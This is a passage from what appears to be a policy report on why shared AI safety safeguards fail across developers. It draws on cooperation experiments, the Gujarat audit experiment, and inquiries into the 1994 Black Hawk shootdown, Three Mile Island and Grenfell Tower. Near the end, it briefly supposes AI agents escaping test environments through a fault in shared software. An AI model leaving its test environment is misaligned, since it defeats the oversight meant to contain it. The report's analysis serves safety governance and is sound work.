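Van Huyck and his coauthors also ran a version in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Nearly all the groups of nine settled at the median from the first round. This version may be the better comparison for safeguards that companies copy from typical industry practice. If so, an early standard, strict or lax, could persist for years because it came first. The two versions also differed in how much a player lost by deviating from the group's lowest or median effort, so the change from lowest to median may not explain the whole difference in results.

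### Paying toward a shared target

A developer can often gain by leaving safety work to others, for example if its rivals pay for research that makes everyone's models safer. The minimum-effort game doesn't include this temptation. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment that does, played in groups of six. Each player started with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. The group had to collect €120, half of all its money. If it succeeded, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money too, with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10% depending on the treatment.

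If every player pays an equal share of the target, €20, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%. The target is therefore clearly worth reaching only at the highest risk. Even then, only about half of the groups reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later paper that used the same set-up as the baseline for its own experiment. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people paid more when the risk was high, but that most groups narrowly missed the target.

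A near miss is the worst result for the players, because they have contributed almost enough to meet the target and still face the loss. One would expect near misses if everyone wants the target met but hopes somebody else will cover the last few euros. A safety arrangement could fail in the same way if every developer did most of what it promised and the total fell just short. An auditor who graded each developer separately might still give all of them fairly good marks.

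The original game had no communication stage, but later experimenters added one. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a version by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three "poor" players pay the maximum for three rounds while three "rich" players paid nothing. Once the players could choose, the rich kept paying much less. When players could announce their intended totals, groups avoided the loss much more often, because the rich signalled that they would make up the difference and the poor believed them. Another team set an intermediate target halfway through the game, which raised the success rate modestly.

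### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether a group can cooperate when its members do not know how much they must contribute to avoid a loss. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05. In the basic treatment, every player lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. Before deciding, each player made a non-binding proposal for the group's total and a non-binding pledge of their own contribution. Each group played for money once, after its members had practised in other groups.

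An equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If the others contribute theirs, a player who gives nothing saves €6 but loses €15.75 (the €15 penalty and €0.75 in lost returns). If the others give nothing, one player can't reach 150 chips alone, so giving nothing is best. As in the interdependent-security model, the game has a good stable outcome and a bad one.

Three more treatments added uncertainty about the penalty, the number of chips needed, or both. The penalty could be anything from €10 to €20, and the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. A computerised spinning wheel set the unknown amounts after everyone had contributed.

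| What players did not know | Average pledge per player | Average contribution per player | Groups that escaped the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the penalty | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Number of chips needed | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation was unharmed when groups were unsure of the penalty but collapsed when they were unsure of the threshold. In 16 of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, total contributions were too low to reduce the risk at all. The other four groups reduced it only slightly, to between 80% and 93%, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

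The payoffs explain most of this. When the threshold is known, the last chip needed saves each player €15. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of the penalty by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer on top of the usual €0.05. The players then face a prisoner's dilemma, because an expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns only €0.20 to that player, although it returns €2 to the group as a whole.

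The same arithmetic indicates how precisely players would have to know the threshold. With a range of 20 chips, an expensive chip is worth €0.80 to its buyer, still less than it costs. With a range of 10, it is worth €1.55. Barrett and Dannenberg tested several ranges in a further experiment, published in 2014. Hurlstone and colleagues report that no group avoided the loss when the range was 100, 30 or 20 chips wide, but 40% did when it was 10 wide. People seem to have responded to the incentives roughly as the theory predicts, though most groups with the 10-chip range still failed when cooperation could have worked.

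The pledges are especially relevant to voluntary commitments. When players knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When they did not know it, they pledged about the same amount, but 82% contributed less than they had pledged, or 75% if the penalty was also uncertain. Someone who saw only the pledges would have had almost no warning that contributions would fall short. Two groups failed even though they knew the threshold, and in each of them one player had contributed far less than promised.

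Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information can help a group recover from a bad start, a question the one-round game left open. They put 240 people at the University of Western Australia into groups of six and used the ten-round game with pledges. The target was $120 in one treatment and anywhere from $0 to $240 in the others. In two of the treatments with an uncertain target, players learned before the sixth round that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to $84–156 did not help, while narrowing it to $108–132 increased cooperation and made the loss less likely, but not reliably. By then a group that had paid nothing could reach at most $120, the middle of the range, so delay had already made recovery much harder.

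This experiment, run by another team in another country with a different game, also confirmed that wide uncertainty undermines cooperation. It gives less support to any particular figure for how much precision is enough. The range of $108–132 extends 10% either side of its midpoint, as did the range of 135–165 chips at which every group failed in 2014. The required precision probably depends on the payoffs.

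### Developers who disagree about dangerous capability

AI developers also face an unknown threshold. Each company chooses the thresholds in its own safety framework without knowing how capable a model must be before it makes a catastrophe likely. Mengesha (2026) makes this comparison in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, arguing that developers will invest too little in precaution if they disagree about where the real threshold is and can't see how others would respond to a warning.

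Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. The 2012 experiment supports only the claim about location. All ten groups succeeded when only the size of the penalty was uncertain, so developers might be able to cooperate without agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be. But even the smallest possible penalty, €10, was large enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so the result is little evidence of how a developer would act if it suspected the danger was trivial or imaginary.

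A promise by all the companies to stop at a certain score on a test of hacking ability may not be enough, for a reason Barrett and Dannenberg suggest. Players in their experiment avoided crossing the known threshold because doing so cost them €15. If companies merely choose a line, crossing it by a little brings no such loss, and everyone knows this. The companies would have to attach a loss to the line themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Large customers or cloud providers could perhaps do something similar by refusing to deal with a developer that crossed the agreed line.

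Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and public agencies would record in advance which events would make them act and what they would do. This would reduce uncertainty about what others intend. But players in the experiment saw one another's pledges before they contributed, and cooperation still collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Mengesha's suggestion that participants post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act, may be more promising. In the experiment, a fine of €1 for each promised chip that a player withheld would have been enough to make keeping the promise worthwhile.

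The developers' problem differs from the students' in two ways that probably make it harder. First, the students all knew the same range and the same odds, so they were uncertain but did not disagree. One developer may be confident that the danger is close while another is equally confident that it is far off. The second would then see little reason to contribute, even if each fully trusted the other to be honest. Second, chips add up, so a generous student could make up for a mean one, but precautions often don't work that way. If five developers hold back a dangerous model and a sixth releases it, the restraint of the five may achieve very little.

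### When no single choice is decisive

A developer might argue that refusing to release a risky model is pointless because a rival will release one anyway. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people behave when they can make this kind of argument. In the baseline treatment, each participant decided alone whether to take money and have a mouse killed, or to give up the money and save the mouse. In the main treatment, participants decided at the same time in groups of eight, and eight mice died if at least one person chose the money. Significantly more people chose the money in groups than alone.

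The number of mice per person was the same in both treatments, but the chance that one person's refusal would save any mice differed. If each of the other seven people has a 20% chance of taking the money, one person's refusal makes a difference only about 21% of the time, because all seven others must also refuse. The researchers asked participants how likely they thought their own choice was to be decisive, and these beliefs explained much of the result. The same pattern appeared when the decisions were about charity instead of mice, and it grew stronger when people went through the experiment a second time.

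Darley and Latané had found a similar effect for inaction in 1968. They let people overhear what sounded like a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% responded, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. Their situation resembles a task assigned to no one, and the volunteer's dilemma describes its incentives. In the mouse experiment, people did harm rather than failing to prevent it, so it is closer to a developer deciding whether to drop a safeguard.

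If developers' decisions depend on what they believe rivals will do, false beliefs can cause harm. Five developers might each be willing to hold back a model but wrongly expect at least one of the others to release it. Each could then release its own and feel little guilt. Credible verification that rivals are holding back would remove this excuse, but if it revealed that a rival was not, the argument that refusal is pointless would become stronger. The experiment does not show which effect would be larger among companies. Companies also differ from the anonymous participants because the public can connect them to the harm by name.

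### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside audits are one way to learn what rivals are really doing, but an auditor hired by the company it audits has a conflict of interest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to choose and pay private firms to audit their emissions. The researchers left this system in place for one group of plants. For another group, selected at random, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had independent staff repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

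Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants. The plants then reduced their pollution. This reduction is the most important result, because auditors could become more honest without any plant polluting less.

The old system produced something close to a common-cause failure. The auditors were separate firms, but the same incentive weakened all their reports at once. The White House Accord is similar in that each company chooses its own auditor. Third-party evaluators that depend on contracts with developers may feel the same pressure, even if nobody asks them to change a finding. An evaluator that expects to lose next year's work over a harsh report has a reason to give the developer the benefit of the doubt.

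The researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid, whether anyone checked the work and eventually what the auditor earned for accuracy. They applied these changes as a package, so their comparison cannot show how much any one part contributed, or that a common fund alone would fix the problem. Repeat measurements may have been essential, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no risk of exposure could do less work. For AI models, repeat measurement would mean a second team rerunning a sample of the evaluator's tests with the same access to the model.

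Pollution is also easier to audit than the safety of an AI model. An inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney and compare it with a legal limit. AI evaluators often disagree about which test to run, and a poor result may mean that the model lacks a capability or that the evaluator failed to bring it out. Honest auditors who all use the same faulty test can therefore make the same mistake, and paying them from a common fund would not correct it. Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators, and few may be able to test the most capable models.

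### From students and factories to AI developers

The Gujarat experiment involved real companies with money at stake, but the laboratory experiments mostly involved students playing for small sums. In the minimum-effort experiment, a typical two-hour session paid between about $6 and $35. A board of directors deciding about billions of dollars might not behave the same way. Larger stakes may make executives think harder, but they also make it more tempting to abandon a costly promise.

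Unlike the students, companies can negotiate for months, sign contracts, exclude a cheat from later deals and ask governments to change the rules. Most of the laboratory games allowed a single exchange of pledges or none, and the players could not change the payoffs. The high failure rates in those games are therefore a poor estimate of how often developers' arrangements will fail. The comparisons between treatments are more useful, particularly where the same pattern appears in different games. The minimum-effort collapse and the effect of threshold uncertainty have both been replicated, which gives more reason to trust them. The audit result comes from one field experiment in one state, although its setting is the most realistic of the five.

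Cooperation was also easier in some ways for the players than it is for AI developers. The experimenters reported the results accurately after each round or game, so players could not hide or misstate their contributions. Membership was fixed, so no new competitors could join. In most games, everyone had equal resources and an equal share of the loss. An experiment closer to the AI industry would give each player a different private estimate of where the danger begins, allow players to conceal their contributions, and let them bargain over several rounds about who checks whom.

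## Official inquiries into accidents with many organisations

People in real organisations, unlike players in a laboratory game, often have to guess who else is involved and what each of them can do. After an accident, it can take years to find out what each person believed the others were doing. Official inquiries are well suited to this because they can usually obtain internal records and question those involved. Inquiries into a military shootdown, a nuclear accident and a fire in a block of flats all found people who were relying on a check that nobody was making.

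### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and the same radar aircraft was controlling both flights. All the aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, in which the United States and its allies protected Kurdish refugees and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone.

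GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the air force's investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, sets out who was supposed to do what:

- The F-15s entered the zone first each day and searched it by radar before other aircraft came in.
- An AWACS, a large radar aircraft, tracked and controlled the others, identified unknown aircraft and warned of threats.
- An officer aboard the AWACS, the Airborne Command Element, could order fighters to break off an attack. Pilots who intercepted an unidentified aircraft had to report to him.
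- The army helicopters carried officials and supplies to Kurdish areas. Their plans changed from day to day, so the daily flight schedule said only that they would fly "as required".

By 1994 the groups had developed different habits. Leveson, Allen and Storey explain in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the helicopters were officially exempt from waiting for the fighters' search because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone. Nobody told the fighter pilots. One AWACS controller was supposed to hand each aircraft over to a second when it entered the zone, but crews did not do this for helicopters. The helicopters rarely went far inside, so two handovers per trip probably seemed a waste of effort. As a result, the helicopters stayed on the first controller's radio frequency, where they could not hear the fighters. They also kept using an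 identification code meant for aircraft outside the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that this was routine and that no one had ever corrected them.

On the morning of the accident, the helicopters entered the zone about an hour before the F-15s and landed at Zakhu. Half an hour later their crews reported that they were leaving for Irbil, deep in the zone, but used a code name for the city. The controller did not recognise the name or look it up, and he assumed the helicopters would stay near the border. Mountains then hid them from the radar, and the symbol that marked them as helicopters disappeared from the AWACS screens.

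The leading F-15 pilot detected and reported something flying low and slowly. An AWACS controller replied that there was nothing on the radar at that position. When the pilot reported it again, the controller confirmed a contact but did not mention that it might be friendly. The fighters' electronic identification equipment gave inconsistent results, so the leader and his wingman each flew past once to look. The leader looked for three or four seconds and mistook the Black Hawks, which had extra fuel tanks on their wings, for Iraqi Hind helicopters, which carry weapons there. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman replied "Tally two". The leader took this to mean two Hinds, but the wingman later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile.

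Almost everyone involved was relying on somebody else's safeguard:

| Who | What they were relying on | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | Someone would tell them about friendly aircraft in the zone | The schedule gave no helicopter times, and the AWACS crew did not warn them |
| Controller handling the helicopters | The helicopters would stay near the border | They had flown on towards Irbil |
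| Airborne Command Element | The pilots would ask for guidance before attacking | They fired without asking him |
| Commander of the whole task force | Every squadron received the helicopters' flight plans | The F-16 squadron he flew with had them only because its leader had gone out of his way to get them |

Nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the air force's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months before the shootdown, according to Leveson and colleagues. The crews were also supposed to meet the day before to coordinate their flights, and after the shootdown Lieutenant General Richard Keller said it was safe to assume that they had, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster*. When investigators asked Captain Jim Wang, the senior director of the AWACS controllers, who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, he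 answered "No one is responsible", according to the encyclopaedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*.

#### Practical drift

The best-known explanation of the accident is practical drift, which Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, described in *Friendly Fire* (2000) as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners write rules for an operation in which every unit depends closely on the others. On most days the units rarely interact and some of the rules seem a nuisance, so each unit adapts them to its own work. Nothing goes wrong, and the adapted version becomes normal. But each unit still expects the others to follow the written rules, and when the units do have to depend on one another, that expectation turns out to be false.

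Snook also argued that adding people can give a false sense of safety, because each person may leave a problem to the others. The AWACS carried extra staff to help the newly arrived crew with local practice. At the time, one was on a break in the galley and another had gone to read and nap.

Practical drift explains the missing handovers very well but is less convincing about the pilots. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored the Airborne Command Element when he told them to break off an intercept of an Iraqi aircraft. The director of air operations then told the fighters' representative that this officer's word was final, so the rule had not quietly faded away. Officials told GAO that the F-15 pilots had a discipline problem and that their rivalry with the F-16 pilots had grown intense. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later, and the task force commander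 thought this was partly why the F-15 pilots hurried. Ladkin (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, goes further and calls Snook's causal analysis "hopeless". That seems too harsh where people followed a local habit, but drift alone does not explain why two pilots fired so soon at slow helicopters that posed no threat to them.

#### Fourteen officers and one trial

The official accounts differed on where the main fault lay. In an opinion that GAO reprinted, the president of the air force's accident board described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters. An air force task force instead blamed two failures by individual crews and saw no sign of a larger problem. GAO found that the board's report had left out the pilots' duty to contact the Airborne Command Element and had wrongly said that this officer had no authority to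 make decisions. GAO thought that correcting these errors would not have changed the board president's conclusion but might have influenced the disciplinary action that followed.

Two military commands investigated a total of fourteen officers for possible offences. One handled the officers connected to the AWACS. Its inquiry officer advised against charging them with negligent homicide, because the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". The other handled the pilots and the task force's senior staff. It charged the wingman with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, but dropped the charges. The investigating officer had concluded that the leader probably announced the attack before the wingman replied, which would have relieved the wingman of his duty to identify the helicopters. The leader testified under a grant of immunity and received a letter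 of reprimand.

Only Wang faced a court martial, for dereliction of duty, and the court acquitted him. One officer received a reprimand as formal punishment without a trial, nine more received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. In August 1995, days after a congressional hearing, the air force's chief of staff disqualified both pilots from flying duties for three years. He also barred three of the AWACS officers, including Wang, from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

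The reasoning in each case may have been sound by itself, since the controllers had not chosen the target and the wingman had not led the attack. But each decision reduced one officer's responsibility because of what another had done, and no single proceeding considered all fourteen together.

In this report's terms, the shootdown was mainly a case of joint erosion. It also exposed an unassigned task, because nobody thought tracking the helicopters was their job. The closest AI arrangement is testing by a third-party evaluator. A developer and its evaluator may each adapt their own rules for keeping a model away from real systems, and the gap between the two sets of rules may not matter until a test gives a capable model unusual freedom. However, Operation Provide Comfort had one commander over all the units. Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders had ordered helicopter flight times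 added to the daily schedule, and they also changed the rules for attacking. AI developers have no common commander, so they would have to negotiate similar changes.

### Three Mile Island and the warning from Davis-Besse

The operators at Three Mile Island made a mistake that another crew had made 18 months earlier. Both crews ran reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), which keep their cooling water under high pressure so that it stays liquid. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve on top of a tank called the pressuriser opens, and it should close when the pressure drops. If the valve sticks open, the reactor loses cooling water, and emergency pumps start adding more.

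On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost feedwater, which normally carries heat away from the reactor. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The pressure then fell, but the water level in the pressuriser rose. A high level there normally means that the reactor has plenty of water, but this time it rose because water and steam were pushing up toward the open valve. The operators trusted the level and cut back the emergency pumps. In 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that this did no serious harm. The reactor was at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

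#### Where the warnings stopped

B&W and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, both investigated. By the spring of 1978, people in three organisations understood that operators at other plants might make the same mistake.

At B&W, senior engineer Bert Dunn wrote in February 1978 that operators needed more precise instructions about when to leave the emergency pumps running. He warned that the mistake at Davis-Besse could well have damaged the reactor's core if the plant had been at full power. The commission said that this warning "fell between the cracks". The department that dealt with customers worried that Dunn's instructions might cause a different problem by filling the system completely with water. It asked another department to settle the point, and still had no proper answer when the accident happened more than a year after Dunn's warning.

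An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out in January 1978 that a misleading water level could cause operators to do the wrong thing. The NRC did not pass this on to the companies that ran the plants.

An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company that had ordered B&W reactors, independently identified the same problem. His analysis reached both B&W and the NRC, which had already received similar warnings from their own staff.

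Relief valves had stuck open nine times at B&W plants before Three Mile Island, but B&W did not tell its customers or emphasise the failures in its training. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, while the reactor was near full power. The operators saw the water level rising and cut back the pumps, as the Davis-Besse crew had done. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and much of the core melted. The accident released little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but it wrecked the reactor.

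The operators relied on B&W's training and their written procedures. Their employer later claimed that it had also relied on the regulator. According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, the employer sought $4 billion from the NRC for failing to report what had happened at Davis-Besse, and the NRC rejected the complaint. Inside B&W, Dunn had raised the problem with the people who could issue instructions, and they had passed a question to colleagues. Each of these steps was a fairly normal way to handle a technical disagreement, but no one was responsible for making sure that an instruction reached the control rooms.

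The engineers in this case reported the danger, unlike the silent parties in the volunteer's dilemma, and at least one of them proposed a remedy. Appointing someone to report incidents would therefore not have been enough. Someone also needed to be responsible for turning reports into instructions, with a deadline for settling objections, and for checking that every plant received the instructions.

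The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the operators' actions turned a minor event into a serious accident. But it put much of the blame for those actions on poor training, confusing procedures, the design of the control room and the failure of several organisations to learn from earlier incidents. The earlier incident at Davis-Besse strongly supports this view, because two crews at two companies misread the same signal in the same way. That is much more likely if their training was at fault than if both crews were careless.

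Nobody had been assigned to give the warning, which mattered so much because B&W's customers shared its equipment and advice, creating the potential for a common-cause failure. Agreements among AI developers to exchange information about incidents resemble this case. An engineer at one company might discover that a widely used safety test gives falsely reassuring results, and write an excellent memo that never reaches the other companies. However, B&W could have warned all its customers without helping a competitor, whereas an AI developer that warns the others may be giving useful information to its competitors. The nuclear industry later set up a peer-review body to spread such lessons.

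### Grenfell Tower

The people who handled the warnings before Three Mile Island seem to have been slow or distracted rather than dishonest, but some of the companies involved at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, had lied. On 14 June 2017 a fire that began in a fourth-floor fridge spread to the outside cladding and then quickly up the building, killing 72 people. A public inquiry's second and final report, published in September 2024, found fault or incompetence in almost every company that had worked on the tower's recent refurbishment, according to the BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*.

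The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* explains that Arconic made the cladding panels from aluminium with a polyethylene core. CEP, a specialist fabricator, shaped them into hollow trays known as cassettes and sold them to Harley, the contractor that fixed them to the tower. In April 2014 Arconic sent Harley a certificate to support the panels' use. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products, had issued it in 2008.

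The certificate would have suggested to Harley that an independent body had examined the panels and found them suitable. But the BBA depended on Arconic for test results, and Arconic had hidden very poor results from it. Global Insulation's *Final report on Grenfell Tower fire released* quotes the inquiry as calling the panels "extremely dangerous" when folded into cassettes.

The insulation behind the panels had a similar problem. Most of it was a combustible foam made by Celotex, which wanted to sell it for use on tall buildings. Celotex tested the foam on a wall containing fire-resistant boards that its marketing did not mention. Housebuilder's *Grenfell Tower tragedy result of decades of failure* reports that the inquiry found the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran the test, "complicit" in the manufacturers' strategy of manipulating tests. The BRE was also the government's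 expert adviser on building safety.

#### Checks that rested on other checks

The inquiry examined the testing, certifying and accrediting bodies as "interlocking parts of the system". The United Kingdom Accreditation Service was supposed to monitor the certifying bodies, which relied on manufacturers for data. The architects and contractors relied on certificates and on one another, and the local council's inspectors relied heavily on what the designers told them. The project's fire engineers wrote in a draft report that the refurbishment would not make it easier for fire to spread outside the building, and that a later version would confirm this, but they never produced that version. The inquiry concluded that each of the parties choosing the materials for the outside wall had thought somebody else was responsible for ensuring the materials were safe.

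The government was outside this circle and could have intervened. It received many warnings about dangerous cladding between 2012 and 2017 and failed to heed them, according to The Independent's *Grenfell Tower fire that killed 72*. This may have been partly because it trusted the BRE, though the inquiry found that ministers and officials had enough information to act.

#### Dishonesty among many contributors

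The Grenfell inquiry blamed particular companies, even though many organisations were involved. It said that "systematic dishonesty" by manufacturers was a "very significant reason" for the dangerous cladding (quoted in Inside Housing, *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding*). It found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the true extent of the danger from the market, and that Celotex had set out to mislead its customers. It also criticised Kingspan, which supplied a small part of the insulation. Arconic has denied misleading anyone. The inquiry had no power to decide civil or criminal liability, and the police ran a separate investigation.

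Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* reports that the inquiry accused the BBA, a certifying body, of incompetence and of an "ingrained willingness to accommodate customers". The inquiry said that the dishonest strategies of Arconic and Kingspan had succeeded largely because the certifying bodies were incompetent and not independent enough. A stricter BBA would probably have demanded the missing fire test results, which an honest Arconic would have supplied without being asked. The BBA's weakness does not excuse Arconic, which knew about the tests and gained from hiding them.

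Grenfell was primarily a common-cause failure. A builder, a landlord and an inspector might all have believed they had checked a panel, but if each had looked only at its certificate, one false impression would have defeated all three checks. The failure extended beyond one building, since hundreds of other tall buildings in England had similar panels. The confirmation that the fire engineers never gave was also an unassigned task, or at least everyone treated it as one.

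The BBA's certification most resembles the outside audit under the White House Accord. An auditor that depends on a developer for both fees and test data has the BBA's two weaknesses, and customers, insurers and governments might all rely on its conclusions. The Gujarat experiment showed the conflict of interest, and Grenfell shows that a client may also deceive its auditor. Paying auditors from a common fund would therefore not help much unless they could also get results that a developer would rather not show them. The AI arrangement is weaker in one way, because the Accord gives no public official a duty like that of council inspectors, who were legally required to check compliance with building regulations, including the rule that the outside walls of a tall building resist the spread of fire.

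### Limits of inquiries as evidence

Investigators start with a disaster and work backwards, so they notice the warnings and shortcuts that led to it. An air force official told GAO that the Black Hawk shootdown involved more than 130 separate mistakes. Yet the operation had flown for over 1,000 days and more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, and many of the same habits must have been present on the safe days. To judge how badly B&W handled Dunn's memo, it would also help to know how many other warnings its managers had received that year and how many turned out to be wrong.

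Hindsight is a weaker objection when people described the danger in advance. Helicopter pilots had complained in October 1993 that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often, and had asked for radios that would let them talk to the fighters, which they got after the shootdown. Dunn's warning and the warnings about cladding also came before the accidents. An inquiry that relies on such records judges people by what they could have known at the time, but it may still exaggerate how easy it would have been to pick out the right warning.

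Witnesses also have reasons to be careful about what they say. Leveson and colleagues point out that the F-15 pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide and that their accounts changed significantly within days. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said that one of his electronic checks had given a friendly response. Nine days later, he told the board that the response had lasted only a second and that he had attributed it to an equipment fault. Both statements may be honest, but the possible charges make it hard to know how much weight to give the second.

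Promising witnesses confidentiality encourages candour but limits what an inquiry can tell the public. The air force began a safety investigation, in which witnesses receive such a promise. The Secretary of Defense replaced it the same day with an accident investigation, which could tell the public more but offered witnesses less protection. However, GAO notes that US law stops courts from using the accident board's opinion about causes as evidence. Witnesses at the Grenfell inquiry obtained an undertaking from the attorney general that prosecutors would not use a witness's oral evidence against that witness, but some Arconic employees in France still refused to testify. An inquiry into an AI incident would face the same choice, and AI developers would also have trade secrets to protect.

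An inquiry can also leave an important question open when it cannot interview key witnesses. GAO found no sign that senior officials had improperly influenced the Black Hawk disciplinary cases, but it could not rule out such influence because the Department of Defense would not let GAO interview the officers who had investigated and decided the cases.

Inquiries rarely study groups in which nothing went wrong, which is their most serious limitation for predicting joint failures. If most military operations have confused handovers, finding one after a shootdown does little to establish how dangerous they are. These three cases cannot show how often shared safeguards fail, or which arrangement is safest.

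The records do contain two partial comparisons. The F-16 squadron had the helicopters' flight plans and the F-15 squadron did not, although both belonged to the same task force and had the same commander. The F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters, so their leader had his own reason to ask for the plans. That suggests a unit is more likely to close a gap between organisations when the gap endangers its own people. At Davis-Besse, operators made the same mistake as at Three Mile Island, but low power and a quickly closed backup valve helped prevent serious harm. Such comparisons are possible only when somebody records what happened on days without a disaster. To make them, AI developers would need to record the tests in which a shared safeguard worked and those in which it failed without consequences.

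## Comparative research on accidents and its application to AI

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared accidents on railways, at sea, in power plants and in the air to find features they share, which an inquiry into a single accident cannot show. They disagree about whether the worst accidents are avoidable and about how much adding safeguards helps. Most of this work is older than today's AI developers, but a few recent papers apply it to them.

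### Warnings that nobody put together

Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared the public inquiries into three major disasters. He found that each had an incubation stage, in which signs of danger accumulated unnoticed. The three disasters had seven features in common:

- Organisations had rigid beliefs about what could go wrong.
- A more noticeable problem distracted people from the dangerous one.
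- Officials neglected complaints from outsiders.
- People had several kinds of difficulty in handling information.
- Strangers to the organisation made the hazard worse.
- Some people did not comply with regulations.
- People played down the danger as it emerged.

Some event then makes the danger obvious, and an inquiry's recommendations turn a confused problem into a clearly defined one.

The January 1968 rail crash at Hixon, in England, fits this pattern. A train hit a heavy road transporter on an automatic level crossing, and eleven people died. About a year earlier, an executive at British Railways had written to the haulage company, Wynn, about vehicles that stop on such crossings. He told the company that it had created the hazard itself, but did not mention that the driver of a very heavy load had to telephone the signalman before crossing. Commercial Motor's *Hixon crash report* quotes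 the inquiry as calling this letter "remarkable for its arrogance and lack of insight". The inquiry thought that the crash would probably not have happened if the letter had mentioned the telephone rule.

The railway knew the rule and the haulier knew how slow its loads were, but the letter did not connect the two facts. AI developers and their customers also know different things about a model, and a developer could easily respond to a customer's report of strange behaviour by blaming the customer.

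### Whether the worst accidents are avoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a catastrophe however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, meaning that one problem leads quickly to the next. A small fault can then spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the design of the system, even if they are rare. Adding a backup may not help, since it is one more part that can interact with the rest.

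Three Mile Island was Perrow's leading example, but it only partly supports his theory. The signals in the control room were confusing. However, after an earlier incident at the Davis-Besse plant, engineers had warned about the mistake the operators later made, and a clear instruction might well have prevented the accident.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Perrow by studying organisations that had few serious accidents despite complex and dangerous work, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They called these high-reliability organisations and attributed their good record to constant training, quick reporting of errors, overlapping checks and a willingness to let the person who knows most decide in an emergency. The report of a 1989 World Bank workshop describes such organisations as both efficient and safe while operating close to the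 limit of safety.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using close calls with American nuclear weapons. The evidence supported Perrow more than the optimists, contrary to what Sagan had expected. An organization with a good safety record may therefore have had many near misses.

AI developers lack much of what the Berkeley researchers thought important. An aircraft carrier has one commander and a crew that repeats the same operations thousands of times, but developers as a group have neither. Perrow's theory applies to some of their joint failures more than others. If one developer loosens its safety framework and others follow over several months, people have time to object, so the coupling is loose. The coupling is tighter when a fault in shared software lets AI agents out of their test environments, because they could do harm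 within minutes.

### Drift under cost pressure

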